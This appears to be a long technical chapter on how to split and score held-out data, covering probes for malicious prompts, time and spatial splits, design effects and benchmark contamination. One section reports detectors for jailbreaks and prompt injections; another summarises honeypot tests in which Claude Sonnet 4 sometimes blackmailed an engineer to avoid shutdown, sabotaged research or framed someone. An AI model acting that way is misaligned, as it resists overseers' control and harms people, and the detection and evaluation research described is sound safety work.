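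Validation data needs the same care as test data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and flag certain kinds of request. Google trained them partly on random traffic from one of its products and used traffic from another for validation and testing. It also gave the validation and test sets different distributions, so that nobody could tune a threshold to the test data's mixture.

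### Leaving one source out

When a benchmark combines several datasets, a simple way to imitate a new source is to train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. These include plain requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (commands hidden in an email or document that an AI agent reads). He collected 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious, ran each prompt through a language model and trained a linear probe on the activations. Two of the datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, share identical system prompts about protecting a password, so he merged them to avoid training on one while testing on the other.

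The table gives AUC for probes on four open models, from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

| Language model | Ordinary five-fold cross-validation | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models looked interchangeable under cross-validation, but when the test dataset was left out of training, the two Qwen models scored about 7 to 9 points below the others. The official test sets that came with six of the datasets did not reveal this either, because they share a source with the training data. With Llama, accuracy on Mosscap was 99.5 percent on the official test set but 79.4 percent when training included no Mosscap prompts.

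The gap may arise partly because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a probe can classify those prompts correctly by recognising their dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89 percent of the time. But a weighted gap of 12.5 points remains on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Fomin also removed 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts, and the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, so he does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The gap may also come partly from differences in the scale of the scores. The best threshold varied widely across left-out datasets, and shifts in scores between datasets can lower a pooled AUC even if the probe ranks prompts well within each one. Such shifts would also hurt a deployed detector, which usually has a single threshold.

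The results also vary widely around the average. On Llama, the probe caught 99 percent of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections through software tools, without having trained on it. On the smallest Qwen model, it caught none of them. On Llama, it caught 43 percent of the requests in HarmBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. A developer can't predict from "0.912 on unseen datasets" alone how the probe will do on the next dataset.

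Fomin points out that if the datasets were built in similar ways, each left-out dataset resembles some of the training data, so the left-out score is too high. If the datasets are unlike anything users will send, the score may be too high or too low. He adds that leaving out a dataset does not imitate an attacker who studies the detector and looks for a way past it.

Holding out a type of attack comes closer to testing that threat. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) trained a detector on prompts generated from shared templates. The detector scored 100 percent on a random tenth of the training pool, where 70 percent of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5 percent on a test made up mostly of three attack types absent from training. The drop reflects both unfamiliar templates and new attack types. Holding out templates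 while keeping every attack type in training would separate the two effects.

Leaving out a source can also show that a gain carries over to it, as it did for the schema search model of Zeng and colleagues. The table gives recall among the model's first ten results, in percent, for all four of their comparisons. The last column is the share of the gain from training that remained when the source was left out.

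| Databases left out | Before training | Trained on all sources | Trained without this source | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER, sample rows only | 12.5 | 48.4 | 44.3 | 89% |
| BEAVER, with table definitions | 42.2 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 117% |
| LiveSQLBench-Large, tables | 59.1 | 74.1 | 69.3 | 68% |
| LiveSQLBench-Large, columns | 20.5 | 33.5 | 32.0 | 88% |

BEAVER has only 209 questions, so the figure above 100 percent is probably noise. BEAVER is still the cleaner test because its databases come from private company warehouses. LiveSQLBench-Large has a smaller counterpart in the same benchmark, and if that counterpart stayed in training, the left-out databases were less new than their name suggests.

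For a company that adapts the model to its own databases, nothing about the schema will be new, so the column "Trained on all sources" is the fair estimate. The left-out scores roughly estimate performance on a database the model has not been adapted to.

### Splitting by time

Many models are used on data collected after their training data, and nobody can list in advance how the new data will differ. A *time-based split* trains on earlier data and tests on later data. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 datasets used to compare methods for tabular data. They found some form of leakage in 11 and judged that 53 may drift over time. Only 15 came with the dates needed to split by time, so researchers often cannot build a time-based test from the standard datasets.

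TabReD has eight industry datasets with dated records, including home insurance offers, loan defaults, restaurant cooking times and delivery times. To see how the split affects results, Rubachev and colleagues also split each dataset at random, keeping the size of each part unchanged. The table gives each method's average percentage improvement over a plain neural network.

| Method | Random split | Time-based split |
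|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | +2.02 | +0.91 |
| Several networks with number embeddings, averaged | +0.96 | +1.28 |
| TabR (looks up similar training rows) | +0.60 | −2.78 |
| One network with number embeddings | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Several plain networks, averaged | +0.28 | +0.67 |
| Plain network with a longer, augmented training | −0.47 | −1.98 |

XGBoost led clearly on the random split and came second on the time-based one. TabR fell from third to last. It bases its predictions partly on the training rows most similar to the new one, and Rubachev and colleagues suggest that old rows become less useful for this as the data drift. They suspect the longer training has a similar weakness, because it may lead a network to memorise difficult rows.

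The time-based split explains only part of TabR's fall. With the same split but only the 20 most useful columns of each dataset, TabR beat the plain network by 1.09 percent. It does worse when drift is combined with hundreds of columns, many of them noisy or redundant, which may interfere with its search for similar rows. Most of its improvement under the random split came from one weather dataset, where that split probably puts readings from neighbouring times in both the training and test data. The time-based ranking is the better guide for anyone deploying a model on many columns and changing data, while a laboratory with a small, stable table would learn more from the random split.

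Splitting by date can also leave the same restaurants and roads in both the training and test data. This is correct if the model will serve the same restaurants next month, but the score then measures performance only at later dates in known places and gives no evidence about another city. The length of the test period should match how the model will be used. If engineers will retrain it every month, a test on data from two years later understates the performance users will get.

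### Training on the test's own kind of case

Developers sometimes create training examples that imitate a test their model has failed. The training data then contains no test examples but shares a template with the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when Anthropic did this with its Claude models. An earlier evaluation had used honeypots, fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical means in 22 percent of runs, averaged over blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

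The team generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and trained Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts reduced the rate only to 15 percent. Responses in which the model also discussed its values and reasons reduced it to about 3 percent. A set almost three times as large reduced it to about 1 percent, so the problem was nearly solved as measured by the test that had revealed it.

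In separate automated audits, which put models in other situations, training on honeypots did not bring a matching improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the problem.

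Training data that resembled the test less gave a better result. In these examples the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model has nothing to gain and no tools to misuse. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered the honeypot rate as much as training on the largest honeypot set, which had 85 million tokens. The model trained on the conversations also did best on the overall measure of misbehaviour in an older version of the audit.

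The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data's distance from the test. The advice examples went through several rounds of rewriting to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. When the team skipped the final rewriting of the responses, the honeypot rate was 19 percent, so unfamiliar scenarios alone achieved little. The two production models also differ in more than their honeypot training. These details do not change the basic finding that once training includes imitations of a test, the test measures performance on a familiar group. A claim about general behaviour needs an evaluation that the training data does not imitate.

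### Holding out records or people

Applied researchers in clinical prediction still disagree about whether to split data by record (record-wise) or by person (subject-wise), years after Little and colleagues published their exchange over the Saeb team's advice. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, a tutorial for health care, traces the problem to hospitals measuring each patient several times, at irregular intervals.

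Some researchers run both record-wise and subject-wise cross-validation. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation* predicts from blood samples whether minipigs will survive radiation, using 24 animals with three samples each. It describes reporting both scores as best practice, on the understanding that the record-wise score is too high and the subject-wise score too low, so the true performance would lie between them.

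The record-wise score can indeed be too high, because each animal's three samples share one outcome and a model can gain by recognising the animal, as in the walking-speed example. But the subject-wise score need not be much too low. The study trained on 22 animals and tested on the other two. If the animals are independent draws from one population, the average score over many such splits estimates how well a model trained on 22 animals does on new ones. It is too low only by as much as training on two more animals would improve the model.

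Little objects that a few held-out subjects may differ from the rest. Such differences make each split unreliable but do not push the average in one direction. The subject-wise score is still noisy here, because only 276 pairs can be chosen from 24 animals and the results of those splits are closely related. But since the score is not systematically low, taking the midpoint between the two scores would mostly bring back the error that the subject-wise split removes.

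Little's mismatch becomes a real bias when the held-out people differ from the intended patients in a known way. If a clinic will see people of all ages but everyone held out is over 80, the score describes the wrong population, even though no person appears in both the training and test data. The remedy is to hold out people who resemble the future patients. Returning to a split by record would not correct the bias.

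### Maps and the distance to the nearest sample

Geographers have had a sharper version of this argument. To map forest biomass, the weight of living matter above ground, they measure trees in a limited number of plots and train a model to predict biomass everywhere else from satellite images and climate data. Nearby places resemble each other (spatial autocorrelation), and a random split usually puts close neighbours of a test plot in the training set. *Spatial cross-validation* prevents this by holding out whole regions or removing all training plots within some distance of the test plot.

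Ploton and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, modelled forest biomass using an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. In ordinary validation, their model appeared to predict more than half of the variation in biomass. When they separated the test data from neighbouring training data, it had almost no predictive power. They concluded that many published maps with good validation scores may rely on satellite and climate variables that have little relation to biomass.

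Wadoux and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. A map's accuracy is its average error over all the places on it. If surveyors choose validation sites at random from the whole map, the average error at those sites estimates the map's accuracy without bias, however strongly neighbouring places resemble each other and however close the sites are to the training plots. In their biomass experiment, ordinary cross-validation came closer to the true error than spatial cross-validation, which was too pessimistic. When the plots were strongly clustered, ordinary cross-validation was also wrong, but by less than spatial cross-validation.

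Two invented surveys show how either side can be right. In the first, plots form a square grid with 10 kilometres between neighbours, so no place on the map is more than about 7 kilometres from a plot. Leaving out one plot at a time tests predictions over 10 kilometres, which is already a little harder than the map's real task. Removing all training plots within 50 kilometres of each test plot would measure predictions at distances that never occur on this map. In the second survey, plots are 1 kilometre apart in tight clusters, with 100 kilometres between clusters. Leaving out one plot tests a prediction over 1 kilometre, but most of the map is tens of kilometres from any plot. The leave-one-out score is therefore far too good, and removing training plots within a wide radius brings the test closer to the real task.

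Milà and colleagues (2022), in *Nearest neighbour distance matching Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for map validation*, turned this into a method. They measure how far each place on the map lies from its nearest training plot. They then remove training plots around each test plot until the distances from test plots to their nearest remaining training plots have the same distribution. The method removes almost nothing on the grid survey and many neighbours on the clustered survey. In their simulations, it gave reliable error estimates in every scenario, whereas removing all plots within a fixed radius usually overstated the error when the map only filled gaps between plots.

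Distance matching settles much of the dispute about map accuracy, although a random sample of fresh validation sites is still safer where the budget allows. It does not show whether the model has learned anything about forests, which was the concern of Ploton and colleagues. A model may fill gaps well only because it interpolates between plots, just as the invoice program can do well on known suppliers because it has memorized their layouts. Such a model may map the surveyed region adequately and still fail in the next country, so testing for this requires holding out a country.

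### When the stricter split also changes the training data

A strict split usually leaves fewer or less varied training examples, and this can lower the score even when the new condition does not. In *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability*, Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025) built a detector that judges whether a table row is real or machine-generated. They used 14 public tables on topics such as income, diamonds and particle physics, and mixed each with an equal number of machine-generated rows.

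The detector reached an AUC of 0.69 on tables absent from training when the training method discouraged it from recognising individual tables, and 0.67 without that method. When it was trained on tables from one domain (social, finance or science) and tested on another, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. Replacing the column names with numbers and adding noise to some artificial rows raised the best result only to 0.55.

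Kindji and colleagues say that the detector probably failed across domains partly because each domain has only four or five tables, fewer than it trained on in the first experiment. The result therefore doesn't show how much the change of domain matters. A fair comparison would train on four or five tables drawn from all three domains and test on other tables. If the AUC then also dropped to about 0.5, the small number of tables would explain the failure. Lavertu's team controlled for training set size by cutting all its peptide training sets to one size, and the enzyme study did so by retraining its models on only the pairs that the strict split had kept.

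Deciding what counts as a domain is also a judgement. "Science" covers shellfish, heart disease, bicycle rentals and physics experiments, which may have no more in common with each other than with a table of house prices. The meaning of a score for "a new domain" depends on whether the label marks a difference that affects the model's performance.

### A split that looks new but is not

A split that sounds strict can also be too easy. Materials scientists train models to predict a crystal's formation energy, which indicates how stable the material is. To show that a model can handle unfamiliar materials, they often hold out a category, such as every compound containing a certain element. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 such tests from three large databases. Each test held out one element,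 one row or column of the periodic table, or one type of crystal symmetry. The researchers trained up to five kinds of model, from decision trees to a language model that reads descriptions of crystals.

Most of the tests were easy. On one database, a neural network called ALIGNN reached an R² above 0.95 in 85 percent of the tests that held out an element, and the much simpler XGBoost did so in 68 percent. ALIGNN also exceeded 0.95 in every test that held out a symmetry group. Symmetry is a poor guide to novelty because a slight distortion can move a cubic crystal into another class, so a training set without any cubic crystals still contains very similar ones.

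To see which test materials were actually unfamiliar, the team projected each model's numerical representations of the materials onto a plane and estimated how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. Test materials in a region with many training materials counted as within the range of the training data.

| Held-out materials | Share within the training range | How the models did |
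|---|---|---|
| Five or more elements | 92% | Error below that of an ordinary random test |
| Any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% | Good |
| Magnesium compounds | 76% | Much worse on the other 24% |
| Hydrogen compounds | 13% | R² of 0.8 on that 13%, poor overall |
| Oxygen compounds | 13% | R² above 0.9 for some of these, near 0 on the other 87% |

The first row matters because earlier researchers had trained large models on simpler materials and cited their success on materials with five or more elements as a sign that large models acquire a new ability to generalise. Li and colleagues found that most of these materials lie within the range of the training data, so the test measures interpolation.

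The choice of test affected both whether more data helped and which model was best. On the easy tests, more training data lowered the error, as it does on random splits. On the hard ones, it reduced the error only a little or increased it. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials raised the error on hydrogen compounds fivefold. The random forest, an older method with one of the weakest results on random splits, was best or second best on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, while ALIGNN still led on the easy elements. Someone who averaged all 700 tests would conclude that bigger models and more data are the way to handle new chemistry, mainly because most of the tests contain little of it.

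The measure of familiarity is imperfect because projecting hundreds of dimensions onto a plane distorts distances, researchers must choose the cut-off for "within range", and density predicts the error only on average. An R² near zero can also make a model seem less useful than it is. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the energy of oxygen compounds, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so a simple correction would make them useful for ranking candidates.

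An easy test isn't necessarily a wrong one. The magnesium test measures how well a model trained on other elements predicts magnesium compounds, which is what a chemist with that task needs to know. But the score alone isn't evidence of extrapolation. To claim that, the developer has to check how far the held-out materials lie from the training data, as in the distance-stratified audits.

Splitting data by date can make a harder test than many elaborate rules do. In earlier work, the same team (Li, DeCost and colleagues, 2022) trained models on the 2018 release of the Materials Project, one of the three databases, and tested them on compounds added in a later release. They report that performance could degrade severely, even though the models had excellent benchmark scores. The split excluded no element or symmetry group. The test compounds were the ones that researchers added next, which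 are also what a model used to search for materials will have to predict.

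## How many held-out conditions are needed, and how should the score be reported?

A group-disjoint test set can contain thousands of examples from only a few groups. If the score is meant to show how well a program reads invoices from new suppliers, its precision depends far more on the number of test suppliers than on the number of invoices. A program that misreads one invoice because the supplier prints the amount in an unusual place will probably misread that supplier's other invoices too, so adding more of them provides little new information.

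### Eleven templates and 1,100 forms

Suppose a test set has G groups of m examples each. Let σ² be the variance of the score on one example, which for right-or-wrong answers with accuracy p is p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two examples from the same group. A group's total score then contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

variance of a group's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

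The bracket is the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of the average score. It comes from Leslie Kish's work on surveys in the 1960s. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent examples that would give the same precision.

*FormStruct-Bench* (Ban, Zhu and colleagues, 2027) tests whether models can recover the sections, fields and checkboxes of a form from its image. It has 100 filled-in forms from each of 70 templates. Each template appears in only one split, with 49 for training, 10 for validation and 11 for testing, so the test set has 1,100 forms in 11 equal groups. The paper does not report ρ, so the 0.3 used below is an assumption, as is the accuracy of 80 percent.

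design effect = 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7

effective sample size = 1,100 / 30.7 ≈ 36

The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,100) ≈ 1.2 percentage points for 1,100 independent forms. With an effective sample of 36, it is about 6.7 points. The result depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
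|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,100 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 553 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 101 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 30.7 | 36 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 11 | 12.1 |

To plan a test set, it helps to write the same formula another way:

(standard error)² = (σ²/G) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Adding examples per group shrinks only the second term in the bracket. With ρ = 0.3, making 10,000 forms from each of the 11 templates would lower the standard error from 6.7 to 6.6 points, while spreading the original 1,100 forms over 110 templates would lower it to 2.3. At 100 forms per template, getting the standard error down to 5 points takes about 20 templates, and getting it down to 2 points takes about 120. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, calculated the same trade-off for 400 texts, with an accuracy of 90 percent and ρ = 0.1. The 95 percent confidence interval extended 4.3 points either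 side of the score with ten texts per person, and 9.3 points with fifty.

A small number of groups also makes the test set hard to balance. Government and immigration forms make up 26.5 percent of the FormStruct-Bench training templates but none of the test templates. Finance, banking and utilities make up 12 percent of the training templates and 36 percent of the test templates. With 11 test templates, moving one changes a domain's share by 9 points. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that they prioritized preventing leakage over matching the domains, and they limit their conclusions to the domains in the test set. They also point out that the test forms have four to six regions each, while the training forms have one to eight, so the score doesn't cover the simplest or most complex layouts.

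### Measuring the correlation

Nobody has to guess ρ once a model has been scored, because the group scores contain the information. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language-model benchmarks. For each group g, add up the differences between its scores s and the overall average s̄, square the total, and sum these squares over the groups:

standard error = (1/n) · √( Σ_g ( Σ_{i in g} (sᵢ − s̄) )² )

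Here n is the number of examples. When the groups are equal in size, this is almost the same as computing one score per group and treating those scores as the data.

The two approaches can give quite different answers if the estimate of ρ is off. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 5,180 questions of one type from 118 expert rules about industrial machines, or about 44 per rule. They report an average ρ of 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of about 130. By that formula, the confidence intervals should be about 6 times as wide as those that ignore the grouping by rule. But when they used each rule's score as one observation, the intervals were only 3.2 times as wide.

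The second figure is more believable. If ρ were 0.9, a model would usually get all the questions from a rule right or all of them wrong, but this happened for only 7.3 percent of rule-model pairs. Working backwards from 3.2 gives a design effect of about 10, a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample of about 500. The published 0.896 may describe the reliability of a rule's average rather than the correlation between two single questions. With either figure, the effective sample is far smaller than 5,180.

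### Resampling whole groups

Some scores, such as F1, have no simple formula for the standard error. For these, researchers often use the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the test set itself and watches how much the score varies. The ordinary version draws single examples and so repeats the mistake of treating them as independent. A *cluster bootstrap* draws groups:

1. Draw 11 templates at random from the 11 in the test set, allowing repeats.
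2. Keep all 100 forms of each template drawn, and count them twice if the template came up twice.
3. Calculate the score.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the scores.

A draw contains only about seven different templates on average, so the intervals reflect how much the score depends on which templates are in the test. A *hierarchical bootstrap* also redraws the forms within each chosen template, which usually gives wider intervals.

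Anglin simulated a classifier that was right 90 percent of the time, tested on 5 to 50 people with about 30 texts each and a ρ of about 0.1. A 95 percent interval should contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples, but an interval that ignored which texts came from the same person contained it only about 65 percent of the time. With fewer than 20 people, cluster bootstrap intervals contained it less than 90 percent of the time. Two methods came close to 95 percent. One was a hierarchical bootstrap that added an invented person with one right and one wrong answer. The other was a formula that used the effective sample size and corrected for the small number of people.

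FormStruct-Bench has 11 groups, so that correction raises the usual multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 2.23, and the assumed score of 80 percent would have an interval of roughly 65 to 95 percent. For small sets of grouped questions, *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model evaluation, recommends a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy.

### Comparing two models on the same groups

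A test with an interval of plus or minus 15 points may still be able to separate two models 5 points apart. Both models face the same templates, and a template that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so the comparison should use the difference between them on each template. A crude way to do this is to count how many templates each model wins. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any template, so one has to win at least 10 of the 11 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

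Differences between two models' scores are often much less correlated within groups than the scores themselves. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions in 14 subjects, for nine pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. The median design effect was only 1.9, even with about 859 questions per subject. For two pairs it was 6.7 and 31.5, because most of the gap between the models came from a few subjects. These estimates are rough because there are only 14 groups, but they vary enough to rule out using one correction for every comparison.

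DiagnosticIQ tested the difference between its top two models and found a p-value of 0.15 when comparing them by question and 0.51 by rule. No two of the four closest leading models differed significantly when compared by rule.

### Choosing settings on new groups

The validation set needs the same kind of split as the test set. Suppose the invoice firm holds out eight suppliers for testing but validates on random invoices from the training suppliers. As the program memorises more of those suppliers' layouts, its validation score keeps rising, even after its accuracy on new suppliers has started to fall. The firm would stop training too late and overestimate the program's accuracy on new suppliers.

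If there are too few suppliers for three fixed parts, *nested cross-validation* by group uses all of them. With 40 suppliers and 20 candidate settings, it could work as follows:

1. Set aside eight suppliers as the outer test fold.
2. Divide the other 32 into four inner folds of eight. Train with each setting on three folds, score it on the fourth, and rotate.
3. Take the setting with the best average, retrain on all 32 suppliers, and score the result once on the eight set aside.
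4. Repeat with the next eight suppliers until every supplier has been in the outer test fold once.

This takes 5 × (4 × 20 + 1) = 405 training runs, but the estimate comes from 40 suppliers instead of eight. The estimate applies to the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, and the chosen settings may differ between outer folds. To build the program it will use, the firm repeats the selection on all 40 suppliers.

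Both the inner and outer loops must keep all of a supplier's rows in the same fold. Baygin and colleagues warn that if the inner loop splits by row, it can choose settings that favour recognising a group. The outer score would still be valid, but the program it measures would be worse. Every other choice that depends on the data should also be made inside the loops. In one of their teaching examples, 60 cases have random labels and inputs that are only noise. Choosing the most promising inputs before cross-validation gives an accuracy of 93.3 percent, while choosing them within each training fold gives 51.7 percent, about what guessing should give.

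### What DomainBed found

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) is the best-known study of how to choose settings for unseen groups. It introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each made up of several domains, such as photos, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers had proposed many methods for training on some domains and predicting on a new one, but had tuned them in different ways or had not said how. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz retrained eight of these methods alongside *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which trains on all the data pooled together. They tried 20 random settings of each method per test domain, repeated the study three times, and chose among the settings in three ways.

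| How the settings were chosen | ERM | IRM | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No method beat plain training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) by more than a point of average accuracy on unseen domains when both used the same rule for choosing settings. But a researcher who tuned IRM (invariant risk minimisation) on the test domain and ERM on the training domains would have reported a gain of 2.2 points for IRM. Tuning both methods on the same domains gave differences of −1.0 and +0.3 points. The +0.3 comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. On the other six datasets, IRM's average was below ERM's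 whichever domains were used for tuning.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method for generalizing to new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They also asked researchers to label any result tuned on the test domain and to limit how often they consult that domain.

DomainBed's second row counts against the advice to validate on whole groups, since leaving out a domain did worse than using held-out images from familiar domains. Most of the gap again comes from the coloured digits. Without them, ERM averages 68.7 with a domain left out and 69.5 with images from familiar domains. Leaving out a domain also means choosing settings using a model trained on fewer domains than the final one.

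Zaveri (2026) later tested the advice more directly in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*. He used two image benchmarks to develop a rule for choosing among 64 settings. The rule keeps the 16 that do best on familiar domains, then picks the one with the best and steadiest scores on left-out training domains. He fixed the rule and tried it on two new benchmarks with 14 test domains. On average, it scored 0.1 points higher than taking the best setting on familiar domains (interval −0.7 to +1.0). It did better on five domains and worse on nine, with differences from −4.3 to +2.7.

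There is little evidence that group-disjoint validation picks better settings for these image models. One likely reason is the design effect. With three training domains, each setting's validation score averages only three groups, which is too noisy to rank settings that differ by a point or two. Group-disjoint validation is still a better predictor of the score on a new group, and it should help more where a setting strongly affects how much the model memorises.

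Comparisons between methods still depend on the rule for choosing which saved version of a model to score. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares the version that did best on the training domains with the one that did best on the test domain. One network was 1.0 point worse than plain training by the first rule and 2.8 points better by the second. Some of that difference is luck, because the second rule takes the highest of many scores on the test data. *PEER pressure* (2025) tuned its settings on the test data, following earlier work, but also compared models chosen without it. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from sensors, reports results under both rules and warns that the one using test data leaks information.

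### A report that a reader can use

Suppose the invoice program is tested on 1,300 invoices from eight test suppliers, with 600 from one supplier and 100 from each of the others. The program is right on 98 percent of the large supplier's invoices, and on 85, 80, 75, 70, 65, 60 and 55 percent of the others'. Counting every invoice equally gives 82.9 percent, which estimates how often the program will be right if new suppliers differ in size as these do. Counting every supplier equally gives 73.5 percent, which is the better forecast for one new supplier.

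| What to report | Invented entry for the invoice program |
|---|---|
| The claim | New suppliers from the same country |
| Score on seen conditions | 96% on new invoices from the training suppliers |
| Score on unseen conditions | 73.5% per supplier, 82.9% per invoice |
| Number of groups and interval | 8 suppliers; 62% to 85% for the per-supplier score |
| Results per group | 55% to 98%, with all eight listed |
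| Remaining overlap | No shared suppliers or duplicate invoices; two test suppliers use billing software that also occurs in training |
| How settings were chosen | On six other suppliers, absent from both training and test |
| Use of the test set | Scored twice; the second run followed a bug fix |

The seen and unseen scores should be reported together because the gap between them shows how much the program depends on familiar suppliers. If some test conditions are less familiar than others, the unseen score can be split into partly and fully unseen conditions, or by distance from the training data. Each group's result is worth listing even when the average looks good. In another of the teaching examples by Baygin and colleagues, a model that reads brain signals is 71 percent accurate on new people overall, but its accuracy on individuals ranges from 50 to 95 percent. When there are only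 three hospitals, they recommend giving each hospital's result, since three groups are too few for an interval to be informative about hospitals in general.

Developers most often leave out the last row. Choosing between versions by their test score inflates the chosen version's score, just as it does with validation data. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a program, and luck moves each version's test score independently by about 2 points. The best of the 20 will then score about 3.7 points above its true accuracy on average, even with no leak in the data. Getting an unbiased score then requires testing on suppliers that nobody has used yet.

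## What can be held out from a model pretrained on much of the web?

If the invoice firm trains a program from scratch, it can make a supplier new to the program by keeping all of that supplier's invoices in the test set. This may not work if the firm starts from a language model that another company pretrained on much of the public web, because that text may include the supplier's sample invoice or the manual for its billing software. For a public benchmark, it may include the test questions and their answers. The pretraining corpus is in effect a second training set, which the benchmark's creators did not choose and usually cannot read.

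### Four million tables from the web

Outsiders could check Tabula-8B for overlap between training and test data because its developers published the training corpus. Josh Gardner and two colleagues built the model in 2024 by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Meta's open language model, on T4, a corpus of about 4 million tables from GitHub and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The model reads a row as text, such as "The age is 41. The educ is 12.", and fills in the missing value. On a benchmark of 329 datasets, given a few example rows from a table, it scored 5 to 15 points above XGBoost and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. The developers estimated that at most a third of the benchmark's tables might occur in T4 and expected this to have little effect on the scores.

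Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, re-examined the model on 165 of these datasets, all from the data-sharing site Kaggle. They searched T4 for test data from the datasets on which the model scored highest and found contamination in eight of the top ten.

In the clearest case, T4 contained a whole test set. The task is to predict whether a woman has paid work from her age, education, family and income, and Tabula-8B was right on 99.6 percent of the rows. All 753 rows are in T4 with their answers, under slightly different column names:

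```
Test row:  kids618 = 3, age = 41, nwifeinc = 77.0, lfp = ?
T4 row:    k618 = 3,    age = 41, inc = 77.0,      lfp = no
```

In other cases, individual records appeared in several tables. One task is to predict which of four price ranges Bitcoin's closing price fell into, given the day's other prices. Gorla and Puduppully looked up two test days and found one in three of T4's files and the other in four, each time with the closing price. They found the same pattern for a second Bitcoin dataset and for datasets of Netflix, Yahoo and Tesla share prices. These five datasets make up half of the top ten.

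None of the Peloton dataset's records appear in T4. The task is to predict the weekday of a workout from data that include the date. Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for one test date together with its weekday, "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday", and found 844 matches in unrelated tables, mostly logs from a power grid. Tabula-8B scored 99.4 percent on this task.

Row-level deduplication deletes a training row if it matches a test row. A rule that compares text will not match "k618 = 3" with "kids618 = 3", and it can also miss a copy that has a different column order or a label written as "no" instead of "0". When a record appears in several tables, the rule has to match every version, because a single missed copy leaves the answer in the training data. The Peloton case has no row to match, so an auditor would have to work out which fact solves the task and then search for it.

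### The same language model without the tables

To find out what the tables had contributed, Gorla and Puduppully fine-tuned a second copy of Llama 3 8B on Alpaca, a dataset of about 50,000 general instructions that contains no tables. All models saw four example rows before each question. The table gives average results on the 119 datasets where the answer is a category. *Lift* is accuracy minus the accuracy of always naming the most common class.

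| Model | Accuracy | Average lift |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common class | 57.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning | 47.7 | −9.4 |
| Alpaca (instructions, no tables) | 58.6 | +1.6 |
| Tabula-8B (tables, no instructions) | 63.5 | +6.5 |

Gorla and Puduppully emphasise that Alpaca reached 92.2 percent of Tabula-8B's accuracy. This is less damaging than it sounds, because always naming the most common class reaches 90 percent. The gain over the untrained model is more informative. Instruction training gave 10.9 points of Tabula-8B's 15.9-point gain, about 69 percent.

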